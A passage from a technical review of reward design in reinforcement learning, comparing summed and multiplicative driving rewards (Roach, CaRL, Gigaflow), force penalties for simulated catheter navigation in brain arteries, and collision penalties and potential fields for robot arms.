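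Hand-written rules set the desired speed, which is 6 metres per second on a clear road and falls steadily to zero as the car approaches an obstacle or a red light. The Roach paper reports that this speed term helped training substantially but also caused problems. On multi-lane roads, Roach slowed down for vehicles in neighbouring lanes because the rules counted them as obstacles. It also tended to collide after right turns because the rules checked only a sector of about 40 degrees and missed people and vehicles to the right. The paper suggests either improving the obstacle detector or designing a reward that doesn't need one.

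Jaeger and colleagues found another fault when they retrained Roach. After about 2 million training steps, the car sometimes stopped at green lights and waited for them to turn red. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stopped car earns 1 point per step there, as much as a car driving perfectly on a clear road. Lights in the CARLA simulator often stay red for a long time and green only briefly.

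Suppose a light is red 80% of the time. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Roach uses, a car that waits there indefinitely collects about 80 points, and a perfect driver collects 100. A learner that drives at the ideal speed but crashes every 20 seconds or so, at 10 steps per second, collects only about 65. Driving becomes the better choice only when the car averages more than about 43 seconds between crashes. (The 90-second limit is easy to get round, since creeping forward for a moment resets the clock.)

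Many training runs eventually got past this stage. Even then, the car slowed as it approached a green light and sped up after passing it, presumably because slowing improved its chance of catching the next red.

### Multiplying progress by penalty factors

CaRL's reward for a step is

$$r_t = RC_t\prod p_t - T,$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step. Each soft penalty factor $p_t$ is 1 when the car respects a rule and lower when it does not, and $T$ is a terminal penalty. A serious infraction, such as a collision, ends the episode. $T$ is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the other serious infractions, which include leaving the road and running a stop sign.

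The speeding factor falls linearly from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. If a one-second forecast at constant speed predicts a collision, this counts as a near miss and sets another factor to 0.5 for the next 500 steps. The comfort factor falls from 1 to 0.5 as the car breaks more of six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. This reduction also lasts 500 steps.

On a 1 km route with a 30 km/h speed limit and 10 steps per second, a car driving at the limit covers 0.83 metres per step, or 0.083% of the route.

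| Step | Progress (%) | Product of factors | $T$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit, no infraction | 0.083 | 1 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 4 km/h over the limit | 0.094 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.047 |
| 8 km/h over the limit | 0.106 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At the limit, soon after a near miss | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.042 |
| The same, with all six comfort limits broken | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Collision at the limit | 0.083 | 1 | 1 | −0.917, and the episode ends |
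| Standing still | 0 | any | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying by the soft penalties also keeps the reward for moving from falling below zero, however many soft rules the car breaks, so the car never does better by standing still. In a sum, a few penalties together can easily outweigh the reward for moving.

### Why the penalties have to be mild at first

An untrained car jerks the wheel and pedals almost constantly, so it can't avoid breaking comfort limits. If the comfort factor could fall to 0, one bad jerk would wipe out 50 seconds of progress rewards, and the car would hardly ever be rewarded for driving. With a minimum of 0.5, it receives half as much reward as a smooth driver but is still rewarded for moving. Other factors can fall to 0 because even an untrained car avoids those infractions some of the time. For example, a car receives no reward while it is in an oncoming lane, but it starts out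 in its own lane.

The terminal penalty has to be small for a similar reason. A policy early in training that drives 20 metres along a 1 km route and then crashes has earned up to 2 points, so with a penalty of 1 it can still score higher than a parked car. A penalty of 10 would leave it with −8 at best, and standing still would be better.

Because of this leniency, CaRL's reward fails the crash test from the audit of driving rewards. Without discounting, a car that drives well and crashes halfway scores 49, while a parked car scores 0. A collision lowers the return mainly by ending the episode, and discounting limits how much future reward is lost. At 0.083 points per step and a discount factor of 0.99, all future driving is worth about 8.3 points, so a crash loses about 9.3 with the terminal penalty. A delay of one step loses 1% of the 8.3 points. By this arithmetic, a 1% risk of a crash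 is worth taking if it saves a little more than a tenth of a second. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same risk would have to save about a second.

Jaeger and colleagues did not include a reward term for arriving sooner because discounting already favours it. But the discount factor then determines how much risk the car should accept to save time, so the choice of discount factor also affects safety.

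### Mini-batches of 256 and 1,024

PPO, the algorithm that trained both cars, repeatedly records a stretch of driving and splits the steps into groups called mini-batches. It then adjusts the policy a little for each mini-batch, in the direction given by the average over that group. Larger mini-batches give less noisy averages. They also make it practical to run many simulators at once, which matters a great deal because CARLA is slow.

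The test, longest6 v2, has 36 routes of 1 to 2 km, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations and surrounding traffic that drives at up to 80 km/h. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction, so a car that completes the route without infractions scores 100. Jaeger and colleagues trained five cars for each combination of reward and mini-batch size and averaged their scores.

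| Reward | Mini-batches of 256 | Mini-batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's summed reward | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL's progress reward | 21 | 38 |

Several earlier teams reported that simple rewards were not enough with other traffic on the road. This experiment produced the same result at the usual mini-batch size of 256, so a designer who tested only that size would reasonably have kept the sum. In Booth and colleagues' grid world, changing the learning set-up also changed how the rewards ranked.

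The score of 34 is a fair baseline, because Jaeger and colleagues had already raised it from 22 by replacing Roach's training settings with ones developed for Atari games. The difference between 34 and 38 is small compared with the variation between runs. The important result is that the larger mini-batch improved performance with one reward and ruined it with the other.

The CaRL paper's explanation is that the summed reward has a local optimum at not driving. Suppose a beginner drives at 3 metres per second on a clear road, 1 metre off centre, with its heading off by 0.2 radians and its steering unsteady. Roach's formula gives it $0.5-0.5-0.2-0.1=-0.3$ points per step, while a car parked straight in the middle of its lane gets 0. Under CaRL's reward, the same driving gets a tiny positive amount and the parked car still gets 0.

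With small mini-batches, random error in the averages may occasionally push the policy out of such a trap. Averaging over four times as many steps roughly halves that error, so the policy may stay trapped for longer. Consistent with this, the cars trained with the summed reward and mini-batches of 1,024 stood still on many routes. By the end of training, they had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer.

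Jaeger and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation. Over a fixed 10 million steps of practice, mini-batches four times as large allow only a quarter as many adjustments, about 39,000 instead of 156,000. Cars that were just starting to accelerate might have needed more adjustments. The progress reward did well with the same reduction, so fewer adjustments cannot fully explain the result, but a longer run with the summed reward would have helped to separate the two explanations.

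### Training on 300 million steps

Since the progress reward worked with large mini-batches, Jaeger and colleagues could spread training over 128 simulators. They trained CaRL on 300 million steps with mini-batches of 16,384, which took a week on one server with eight GPUs. The driving score rose to 64, from 31 for a similar car trained on 10 million steps with mini-batches of 1,024. The number of steps and the mini-batch size changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The score is evidence that the progress reward scales, but not that it scales better than every summed reward, because nobody trained a car on Roach's reward at this scale.

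Part of the gain depended on a wider view of the road. CaRL's input covers 78 metres ahead, compared with 30 for Roach, and shows the planned route only at junctions, so CaRL has to choose its own lane elsewhere. With little training, these changes lowered the score from 41 to 31 because the car took wrong turns more often, although it hit other vehicles about a third less often. More training recovered much of the lost score.

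In the final comparison, CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach, and pedestrians about a forty-fifth as often. This is a large improvement in safety, but Roach used its original settings and had a thirtieth as much training as CaRL. CaRL's most common remaining failures are missing motorway exits and being hit by cars that run red lights.

PDM-Lite, a planner made of hand-written rules, still scored higher than CaRL, at 73. It completed every route and hit vehicles about half as often. It had an unfair advantage, because it knew which dangerous situation was coming and some of its details, and it had special rules for some of these situations. It also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4, which may have helped it avoid collisions.

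Jaeger and colleagues also trained CaRL on nuPlan, a simulator that recreates 15-second scenes from recorded real driving. CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other cars replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to it. The best earlier planner that relied on learning alone scored 89.6 and 82.7. A rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, again did better, scoring 92.8 and 92.1. It compares 15 ways of following its lane, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* argues from its success that this benchmark hardly tests whether a car can deal with other drivers.

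The progress reward alone caused a problem on nuPlan, where a scene continues after the car has finished its route. A crash after that point could no longer reduce the car's reward, so the car learned to drive aggressively and did less to avoid collisions. The designers therefore added a constant survival bonus of 0.4 points per step and scaled the progress reward down to 40%. The result is hardly a single progress reward, because over a full scene the car can earn 60 points for surviving and only 40 for progress. A car that stood still safely for 15 seconds would collect 60 points.

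### Summed rewards that also scale

A second nuPlan experiment by the same team shows that adding terms can work with large mini-batches. The team took the factors for near misses, comfort and speeding out of the product and added them to progress as separate terms, weighted as in nuPlan's own score. With mini-batches of 8,192 and twice as much practice, CaRL scored 93.9 and 93.1 in the two kinds of traffic, beating PDM-Closed in both. The extra practice may explain some of the gain.

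In preliminary tests in CARLA, this summed reward made driving worse because the car got stuck standing still. On nuPlan, each scene starts with the car already moving at the speed of the recorded human driver, and a car that stops may be hit from behind by replayed traffic, so the policy is much less likely to learn to stand still. This supports the local-optimum explanation and suggests that summing reward terms is harmful only where standing still earns a good reward.

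Gigaflow, the self-play system reported to drive millions of kilometres between incidents, is the strongest counterexample to a general rule against summed rewards. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) add up rewards for reaching goals, avoiding collisions and staying centred and aligned in the lane, with penalties for running red lights and stop signs and for harsh movements. They trained with PPO on batches of 256,000 steps, 250 times the size at which Roach's reward failed. A single policy beat the best specialised systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks without training on any of them.

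Gigaflow differs from Roach in several ways that could explain this. Its policy receives each car's randomly drawn reward weights as input, so it learns many driving styles at once. It also trained for a trillion steps, counting every car in the simulation. Jaeger and colleagues point out that their tuned nuPlan policy scored 93.1 on that benchmark, against Gigaflow's 93.8, with a thousandth of the steps. They suspect that learning so many styles is part of why Gigaflow needs so much training.

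The size of the terms probably matters too. In the version of this reward that Sisask and colleagues used for Tartu, a car parked perfectly in its lane earns at most about 0.013 points in five seconds from the position and heading terms, while reaching a waypoint in that time earns 0.25. Under Roach's reward, a car waiting at a red light earns as much as one driving perfectly. So a designer who wants to keep a summed reward should check how much a motionless car would earn.

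Sisask and colleagues did not reproduce Gigaflow's success in CARLA. On one set of routes, their two models scored 30 and 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. They had trained much smaller models on a different map, so the result is weak evidence about summed rewards in general, but some of the failures came from the reward. Their simulator marked a red light with a line across the incoming lane only, and in about 16% of the red-light violations they reviewed, the car had gone around the line through the oncoming lane. CaRL's reward would discourage this because driving in an oncoming lane earns no progress. The cars also often failed to stop at stop signs when nobody else was coming. Combining the reward terms differently would not have fixed this, because none of them encouraged stopping there.

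### How simple a driving reward can be

CaRL's reward has six conditions that end an episode and five soft factors, so it is simple mainly in how it combines them. One factor reduces the reward as the car moves away from the centre of its lane. This prescribes a way of driving, but Jaeger and colleagues kept it because cars trained without it ignored lane markings. The results are a good argument for rewarding progress and penalising harm directly, rather than scoring a car on how closely it follows a rule-based driver. They don't support using sparse rewards, because CaRL's reward is dense.

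Studies that remove more of the terms suggest that something has to replace them. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, a car trained by self-play on goals, collisions and leaving the road scored only 67 on the nuPlan benchmark, with 39 out of 100 for comfort. It made good progress but often came too close to other vehicles. A more complex reward with terms for comfort and lane position made the driving more humanlike. The larger problem was that both cars caused many more collisions among rule-based traffic than among copies of themselves, where they caused almost none. The gap was wider with the complex reward. *PerlAD* (2026) trains a car on the sum of a distance term and terms for collisions, lane keeping and progress. Training on the distance term alone led to a low driving score because it left out important driving constraints.

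Human driving can supply some of what a short reward omits. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, combine a minimal reward for reaching goals safely with 30 minutes of human demonstrations. They argue that cars trained purely by self-play can learn effective habits that people would find alien, and that adding reward terms to correct them is laborious and brittle. *DriveMLP* (2026) departs much further from CaRL by rewarding a car for staying close to a recorded expert's position and speed. The episode ends if the car strays too far, because the other vehicles in the recording would no longer be responding to what it does.

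*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of methods for improving driving models after their initial training, lists several recent systems that still sum hand-weighted reward terms, and others that learn the reward or take it from a benchmark's score.

### Driving from camera images

CaRL received the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and pedestrians from the simulator. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used CaRL's reward to train a car that drives from camera images. It started with a vision-language-action model trained by imitation and used reinforcement learning to make limited corrections to the model's planned path and speed. On longest6 v2, the driving score rose from 18 to 40, and the share of routes completed successfully rose from zero to a quarter.

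Driving again improved as mini-batches grew, with scores of 13 for mini-batches of 256, 25 for 1,024 and 40 for 4,096. But training also got longer, from 10 million steps to 40 million and then 100 million, so mini-batch size may have had little effect. The study is the closest thing to an independent replication so far, and it shows that the reward can work with imperfect perception. However, Shi and colleagues did not train the same model on a summed reward, so their results add no evidence to the comparison with Roach.

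Neither team tested its car on a real road, and Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL in the same simulated towns where they tested it. They also tried only PPO, which learns from rewards added up over many steps. They expect that their reward may be harder to use with algorithms that rely more on step-to-step estimates, because it gives less feedback along the way. One of the algorithms they name is soft actor-critic, which Deflesselle and colleagues used for their parking rover.

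## Catheter navigation in brain arteries with a force penalty

A wire inside an artery can hardly avoid touching the wall, so a designer who wants to protect the artery has to decide how much force is too much and how much reward the robot should lose for exceeding it. Robertshaw, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for safe autonomous two-device navigation of cerebral vessels*, tested a force penalty in a simulated stroke treatment. In arteries the robot had not trained on, the penalty lowered the success rate when added to one reward and raised it when added to another.

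### Steering a wire to a clot

Many strokes happen because a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. In a *mechanical thrombectomy*, a doctor removes the clot by working through the blood vessels. The doctor first moves a guidewire and a catheter (a thin tube) from the groin or wrist up to the internal carotid artery in the neck. The doctor then pushes a much finer micro-guidewire and micro-catheter through that catheter to the clot, usually in the middle cerebral artery, and swaps the micro-guidewire for a device that pulls the clot out.

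The treatment works best soon after the stroke, but many patients live far from a hospital that offers it, which is a major reason to automate it. Its risks include perforated vessels, at a rate of about 1%, and tears in the vessel lining, at about 2%, according to Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues (2026) in *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics*.

The 2025 study simulated navigation from the neck to the middle cerebral artery. The robot sets how fast each device slides and turns about 7.5 times a second. The wire's tip is curved, so the robot must turn it to enter the right branch. The policy receives the positions of the target and of three points near the tip of each device, in two-dimensional coordinates like those a computer could extract from an X-ray image. It receives no map of the arteries. An episode ends when the wire comes within 5 mm of the target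 or after 200 steps, about 27 seconds.

### A rupture threshold based on a rabbit's vein

Robertshaw and colleagues measured safety by the force at the tip of the micro-guidewire, which they compared with a rupture threshold of 1.5 newtons, roughly the weight of 150 grams. Jackson, Crinnion and colleagues (2023) derived that threshold in *Comparative verification of control methodology for robotic interventional neuroradiology procedures* from an experiment in which a 0.4 mm needle punctured a rabbit's vein at 0.15 newtons. They estimated that a human artery could plausibly withstand ten times that force, and divided the rabbit figure by ten to get a "desirable" maximum of 0.015 newtons. The two limits differ by a factor of 100, and neither was measured in a human artery.

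Jackson and colleagues also recorded the forces that nine doctors applied in a simulated thrombectomy. The forces on the vessel wall seldom exceeded 0.3 newtons. Only one of the experienced doctors exceeded 0.6 newtons, and at only two points.

The 2026 position statement, which draws on a panel of 22 experts, notes that nobody has a meaningful way to measure these forces in patients and relate them to complications, so there is no agreed level of excessive force. It suggests comparing a robot's forces with an expert's on the same route instead of with a fixed threshold, although no suitable method exists yet.

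### Learning a reward from demonstrations

In the 2025 study, the researchers tested a hand-written dense reward, a reward learned from demonstrations and a weighted sum of the two, each with and without a force penalty.

The learned reward comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward. An algorithm takes recordings of a skilled person doing the task and looks for a reward function under which those movements would be good choices. Many reward functions fit the same recordings. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every movement equally good. The *maximum-entropy* version therefore assumes that the person chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

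$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{R(s,a')}}.$$

If there are only two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time. The algorithm adjusts the rewards so that the predicted choices match the recorded behaviour but are otherwise as random as possible.

Robertshaw, Karstensen and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous navigation of catheters and guidewires in mechanical thrombectomy*, had already tried this on the route from the groin to the neck, in a single set of arteries and without a force penalty. The robot reached 96% of its targets with the dense reward, 48% with a reward learned from 20 demonstrations, and 100% with the two combined.

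The learned reward did badly on its own because the wire entered the wrong branch. In one example it went up a vertebral artery, which runs about 10 mm from the internal carotid artery at its upper end but branches off much lower down. The researchers suspect that the learned reward ignored vessel walls, so the wire could score well if its straight-line distance to the target was small. Hand-written rewards that use straight-line distance can have the same fault. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Prior Knowledge-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Method Enhancing Autonomous Guidewire Navigation*, point out that this distance can grow while a wire advances along the correct path, so they measure distance along the vessels instead.

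### The six rewards

The dense reward in the 2025 study also measures distance along the arteries. If $\Delta d$ is the change in that distance during a step, the reward is

$$-0.005-0.001\,\Delta d,$$

plus 1 on reaching the target. If distance is in millimetres, a wire moving at its top speed of 40 mm per second earns about 0.0053 per step for progress, just enough to offset the fixed cost of 0.005.

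The distance term is a difference of potentials without the discount factor, like the guiding terms Jeon and colleagues used for a running humanoid. It should therefore have little effect on which policy is best. A wire that never moves loses 1 point over the 200 steps.

For the learned reward, a robotics engineer used a keyboard to steer the simulated devices in ten patients' arteries. The combined reward is the dense reward plus 0.001 times the learned reward. The learned reward is not a potential, so it can change which policy is best.

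The penalised version of each reward subtracts

$$0.01\,(F-0.85)$$

at every step when the tip force $F$ exceeds 0.85 newtons. The researchers chose this limit because the engineer's forces never exceeded 0.80 newtons. The policy does not receive the force as an input, so a robot trained this way would not need a force sensor during treatment.

### Results in familiar and unfamiliar arteries

In the first experiment, the researchers trained and tested the robot in the same patient's arteries, but used different targets for testing. In the second, they trained it in the arteries of ten patients, randomly stretched and shrunk to vary them, and tested it in those of two new patients. They left the learned reward out of the second experiment because it had performed so badly on its own. Each cell in the table gives the result without the force penalty, then with it.

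| Arteries | Reward | Success | Time per success (s) | Mean tip force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same patient | Dense | 100% → 97% | 3.8 → 3.8 | 0.29 → 0.25 |
| Same patient | Learned | 44% → 44% | 8.1 → 15.6 | 0.30 → 0.28 |
| Same patient | Combined | 100% → 96% | 5.0 → 6.9 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| Two new patients | Dense | 93% → 78% | 8.1 → 4.5 | 0.29 → 0.24 |
| Two new patients | Combined | 88% → 96% | 13.6 → 7.0 | 0.27 → 0.24 |

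In the familiar arteries, the penalty lowered success by 3 or 4 percentage points with the dense and combined rewards, but neither drop was statistically significant. The paper gives no significance test for the larger changes in the new patients. Each test had 80 attempts, so the percentages mean that successes fell from 74 to 62 with the dense reward and rose from 70 to 77 with the combined one. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p-values of about 0.01 for the fall and 0.08 for the rise. The fall is therefore hard to explain by chance variation in the test attempts, but the rise could easily be due to it.

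The reduction in force was statistically significant for both rewards in the new patients, but it was only 2% or 3% of the rupture threshold. No test, with or without the penalty, produced a force above 1.0 newton, so all the policies were already well below the limit if 1.5 newtons is the right one. If the right limit is 0.015 newtons, even the lowest average force of any policy was 16 times too high.

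The shorter average times are hard to interpret because they include only successful attempts. With the dense reward, the penalty led to 12 more failures. If those 12 attempts would otherwise have succeeded in about 26 seconds each, just inside the time limit, excluding them would be enough to cut the average from 8.1 seconds to 4.6, so the robot may have been no faster on the attempts it completed. Extra failures cannot explain the shorter time with the combined reward, where the average halved while the number of successes rose.

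Robertshaw and colleagues conclude that the combined reward with the penalty worked best. Its success rate of 96% was not significantly different from the plain dense reward's 93%, but it led to less force. Without the penalty, adding the learned reward improved neither success nor speed. This combined reward was slower than the dense one in both experiments and succeeded less often in the new patients, so the advantage the group found for it in 2024 did not carry over to this task.

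### A penalty smaller than the cost of a step

At 1.0 newton, the highest force in any test, the force penalty is $0.01\times0.15=0.0015$ per step. The time penalty is more than three times as large, at 0.005 per step. At the rupture threshold of 1.5 newtons, the force penalty is 0.0065, equal to the time penalty for 1.3 steps. The robot would therefore score higher by pressing that hard for one step if this saved it more than about a sixth of a second.

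The penalty is so small that success cannot have fallen because the agent learned to keep the wire still. A heavy collision penalty can make staying still the best option for an untrained agent, but here a motionless wire loses 1 point. A wire that presses at 1.0 newton for 60 steps and then reaches the target gains 1 point and loses 0.09 in force penalties and 0.3 in step penalties, for a net gain of 0.61. Failed attempts with the penalised dense reward also still covered 84% of the distance on average, by the paper's measure.

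It is less obvious how such a small penalty lowered the average force, since it does not apply to forces below 0.85 newtons. The standard deviation of the force was larger than the mean, so the wire probably touched the wall lightly much of the time and pressed hard at other times. Avoiding a few long, hard presses would reduce the average.

The penalty may also have mattered more during training than the test forces suggest. The paper gives forces only for the selected policies, and an untrained robot may have pressed much harder. A force of 5 newtons would subtract about 0.04 points from its reward per step, as much as eight steps of delay would.

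### Why the effects might have differed

The researchers suggest that the combined reward with the penalty best balanced force, time and distance. This is possible, but it mostly restates the result, and a designer could not have used it to predict which reward the penalty would help.

They also suggest that procedures may have been faster because a robot that avoids pressing hard catches its tip on the wall less often and faces less friction. This fits the results for the combined reward in the new patients, but it does not explain why success fell with the dense reward, or why the penalty gave no speed-up in the familiar arteries and made the robot slower with two of the three rewards.

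The learned reward may have led the robot to take gentler routes instead of pressing, because it was based on the engineer's demonstrations, in which the force never exceeded 0.80 newtons. The dense reward with the penalty only discourages hard contact. The study did not test this explanation, and the learned reward's poor results when used alone count against it.

Chance differences between training runs are at least as plausible an explanation. The force study compares one selected policy per reward and reports no repeated runs. Moosa, Robertshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking reinforcement learning algorithms for autonomous mechanical thrombectomy*, stress how much performance depends on a learning algorithm's settings. The researchers in the force study also adjusted the reward weights by trial and error, checking success, time and force after each change, so the weights may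 have suited some rewards better than others.

The way the researchers selected policies adds to the uncertainty, because it probably makes all the success rates somewhat too high. They evaluated the robot every 250,000 training steps and kept the version with the highest success rate, and the published figures apparently come from those same test attempts. A policy with a true success rate of 90% would score at least 96% in about one evaluation in 28, and a full run of 10 million steps has 40 evaluations.

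The selected policies were also trained for very different numbers of steps. With the dense reward, the penalised policy had about 2 million steps of training and the unpenalised one had 4 million. With the combined reward, the penalised policy had 7 million and the unpenalised one had 6.25 million. (The paper's tables give numbers a hundred times larger, which contradicts its stated training length and is probably due to a misplaced decimal point.) The policy with the least training performed worst. If its training continued to 10 million steps, no later version improved on this early result, which would suggest unstable learning.

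Two test patients are also a very small sample. If the researchers divided the 80 attempts evenly between the left and right sides of both patients, each artery had 20 attempts, and one difficult bend in a single artery could account for all 12 extra failures. The simulated arteries had rigid walls and contained no blood. The researchers argue that rigid walls are reasonable for this part of the route, but the position statement recommends deformable vessels for all but the simplest tests.

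The study also didn't test a purely sparse reward, so it can't show whether the distance term helped, or how a force penalty would affect a robot otherwise rewarded only for reaching the clot. Because it tested only one penalty weight and one force limit, it can't show whether a larger penalty would have made the robot much gentler or stopped it from learning.

### Catheter robots since the force study

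Later catheter studies have mostly left force out of the reward. In *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models*, Robertshaw, Fischer and colleagues (2026) returned to the route from the groin to the neck and measured tip force only when testing. They compared soft actor-critic, the algorithm from the earlier studies, with one that learns to predict the results of its actions and plans with those predictions. In simulated arteries from five new patients, the planning method raised success from 36% to 58%, while the mean force rose from 0.13 to 0.15 newtons. The researchers consider this increase acceptable because the forces remain far below 1.5 newtons.

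The increase also shows why force is hard to compare between policies with different success rates. A wire that gets further may have to pass more difficult bends, so a policy can have a low measured force partly because it fails early. In the 2025 study, early failure could have contributed to the lower force with the penalised dense reward, but not with the combined reward, where success rose.

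The dense reward in this 2026 study has a step penalty of only 0.00015. If the researchers had added the old force penalty, it would have been ten times the step penalty at 1.0 newton, compared with less than a third of the step penalty in the old reward. A force penalty that worked with the old reward might therefore need a different weight with the new one.

*Progressive Experience Fusion for Multi-Task World Model Control in Endovascular Navigation* (Robertshaw, Boels and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward and trained a robot on 30 patients' arteries. The robot reached 90% of its targets in ten new patients' simulated arteries. In a 3D-printed model of one new patient's arteries, it reached 60%, or 67% after extra practice in a simulation of that patient. The paper does not report tip forces, so it is unknown whether the wider training also made the robot gentler.

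Another option is to control contact outside the reward. In *Learning Expert Strategy for Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Intervention via Decoupled Procedural Execution*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to propose movements and added a separate controller that adjusts them before the robot acts. The controller predicts the wire's path a few steps ahead and limits how sharply the wire turns and how far it strays from the centre of the vessel. Success stayed above 85% as they increased the controller's influence from zero to half its maximum. The paper is inconsistent about the training reward, since one passage includes a penalty for coming too close to the wall and another leaves wall limits to the controller.

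This controller limits position rather than force, so it protects the wall only indirectly. It also prescribes a route, and according to the position statement, the centre of the vessel is not necessarily the best path for a thrombectomy. None of these later studies trained the same robot with and without a force penalty, so the 2025 experiment is still the most direct evidence of how such a penalty affects a catheter robot.

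## Mobile robots: the size and timing of collision penalties

The catheter study tried a single penalty weight, but researchers who train robots to move among obstacles have varied both how large the penalties are and when in training the penalties start. The clearest test of size used a simulated arm that, like a mobile robot, had to get past obstacles without touching them, in this case two.

### Raising a collision penalty from 0.2 to 10

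In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Ziyi Hao trained a simulated Panda arm to move its hand to a target behind two upright pillars, each 30 mm in radius. The straight line to every target passed through at least one pillar. The arm could not observe the pillars, but they stood in nearly the same places in every episode, drifting by up to 15 mm, so it could learn roughly where they were from the reward.

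At each step the arm lost 0.05 points plus its distance from the target in metres, and it lost another 0.2 points if its hand was inside a pillar. It gained 5 points for reaching the target. Smaller terms rewarded progress and smooth movement. The simulated pillars were not solid, so the hand could pass through them, and a collision did not end the episode. The hand moved up to 50 mm per step, so crossing a pillar took one or two steps and brought a collision penalty of 0.2 to 0.4 points. At 20 cm from the target, the arm lost 0.25 points for each extra step of a detour, so going around a pillar was hardly worthwhile.

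Hao therefore raised the penalty to 5 and then to 10, leaving the rest of the reward alone. In a separate version, the penalty stayed at 0.2 but the arm also paid for coming close. If $c$ is the distance in millimetres from the hand to the pillar's surface, the arm lost

$$1.5\left(\frac{80-c}{80}\right)^2$$

points per step for each pillar within 80 mm. That is 1.5 points at the surface, 0.38 at 40 mm and nothing from 80 mm outwards.

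Hao then tested the trained arms with thicker pillars. An attempt counted as a safe success if the hand arrived without touching a pillar.

| Reward | Training runs | Clearance in training set-up | Safe success, 30 mm pillars | 40 mm pillars | 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Penalty of 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Penalty of 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
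| Penalty of 0.2 plus distance cost | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Making the penalty 25 times as large had no clear effect on clearance. A collision penalty applies only on contact, so it doesn't make a gap of 50 mm any better than a gap of 1 mm, and the shortest route that avoids contact passes right next to the pillar. The penalty of 10 helped somewhat, perhaps because the pillars drift and an arm in training moves partly at random, so a route that close sometimes ends in contact. But only 3 of the 10 runs kept more than 20 mm of clearance.

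The distance cost gave no significant advantage in safe success when the pillars were their original size. It protected the arm against a change in pillar size that the arm could not detect. Varying the pillars' size during training might have given the same protection, but Hao deliberately didn't do so, to test the arm on unfamiliar sizes.

Better sensing did not make up for the lack of a distance cost either. Hao trained some arms that could observe each pillar's position and size. Without the distance cost, they still hit a pillar in 13.5% of attempts with pillars of the original size and 83.1% with the largest. Hao tentatively suggests that the penalty was too small to make a detour worthwhile, even with the extra information.

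### A potential field that changes the best policy

Engineers call this kind of distance penalty an *artificial potential field*, after a planning method in which obstacles repel the robot. Despite the similar name, it is not potential-based shaping and does not preserve the best policy. Potential-based shaping would return the lost points when the hand moved away, but under this penalty a hand that spends three steps 10 mm from a pillar permanently loses about 3.4 points.

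With the extra clearance, the hand's path was 19% longer, and at the original pillar size 5.7% of attempts ended without reaching the target. Most of the missed targets were at the far edge of the work area, and Hao did not establish why the arm failed to reach them.

The weight of the field must also be chosen carefully. In runs with half the weight, clearance was only 25 mm and the arm hit the thickest pillars in 43% of attempts. Doubling the weight nearly eliminated collisions, but 3 of 10 runs never learned to reach the target.

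Those three failures probably came from training, not from the reward itself. An arm that stops 0.4 metres short loses 0.45 points per step, or 45 over a 100-step episode. Reaching the target takes about ten steps, and even if the hand were inside a pillar for all of them, the doubled field would subtract only about 30 points. Moving to the target therefore still scored higher than stopping short, but some of the arms never learned to do it.

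At its normal weight, the field also made training safer. Half of the runs with the field had stopped colliding for good by the first check, at 15,000 steps. With only the penalty of 0.2, the median run took about 127,500 steps to reach that point. The field gives the arm information before contact, whereas a collision penalty gives it none until the hand is inside the pillar.

Hao first tried ending the episode at a collision. Without the field, the arm then learned to collide every time. A likely reason is that hitting a pillar brought a single penalty of 0.2 points but stopped a loss of 0.45 points per step.

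The study tested only two raised penalties in one simulated task, so a larger penalty might produce a wider gap. It also checked only the hand for collisions, not the rest of the arm. Within those limits, it is good evidence that a designer who wants clearance should reward it directly rather than rely on a severe collision penalty.

### An arm that stopped pressing the button

A penalty can also be so large that a robot avoids contact it needs to make. In the button-pressing test in *Trajectory First*, greatly raising the collision penalties led an arm to avoid the button. Even the ordinary reward left little room for error. At each step, the arm earned 2.5 times the distance it had pushed the button down and lost up to 0.2 points for hitting the box around it. If the simulator measures distance in metres, the arm earned 0.05 points per step for pushing the button down by 2 cm and lost 0.15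 for hitting the box with a force of 20 newtons.

Even with the ordinary penalty, one of the methods tended to produce policies that didn't press the button. It explored by randomly changing the policy network's weights, which made the arm hit the box often. Other methods produced policies that pressed the button under the same reward. Whether a penalty is too large therefore depends partly on how the robot explores, so a designer can't tell from the reward function alone.

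The collision penalty in the formula can also differ from the one the robot receives. In a maze task from the same paper, the penalty is nominally 100 points, but the researchers limit the reward for any single step to between −1 and 2, so the robot can never lose more than 1 point in a step.

The arm learned despite the raised penalties when it started from successful movements that a separate search had found. A designer without such movements can instead delay the penalties until the robot has learned the task.

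### Teaching the task first

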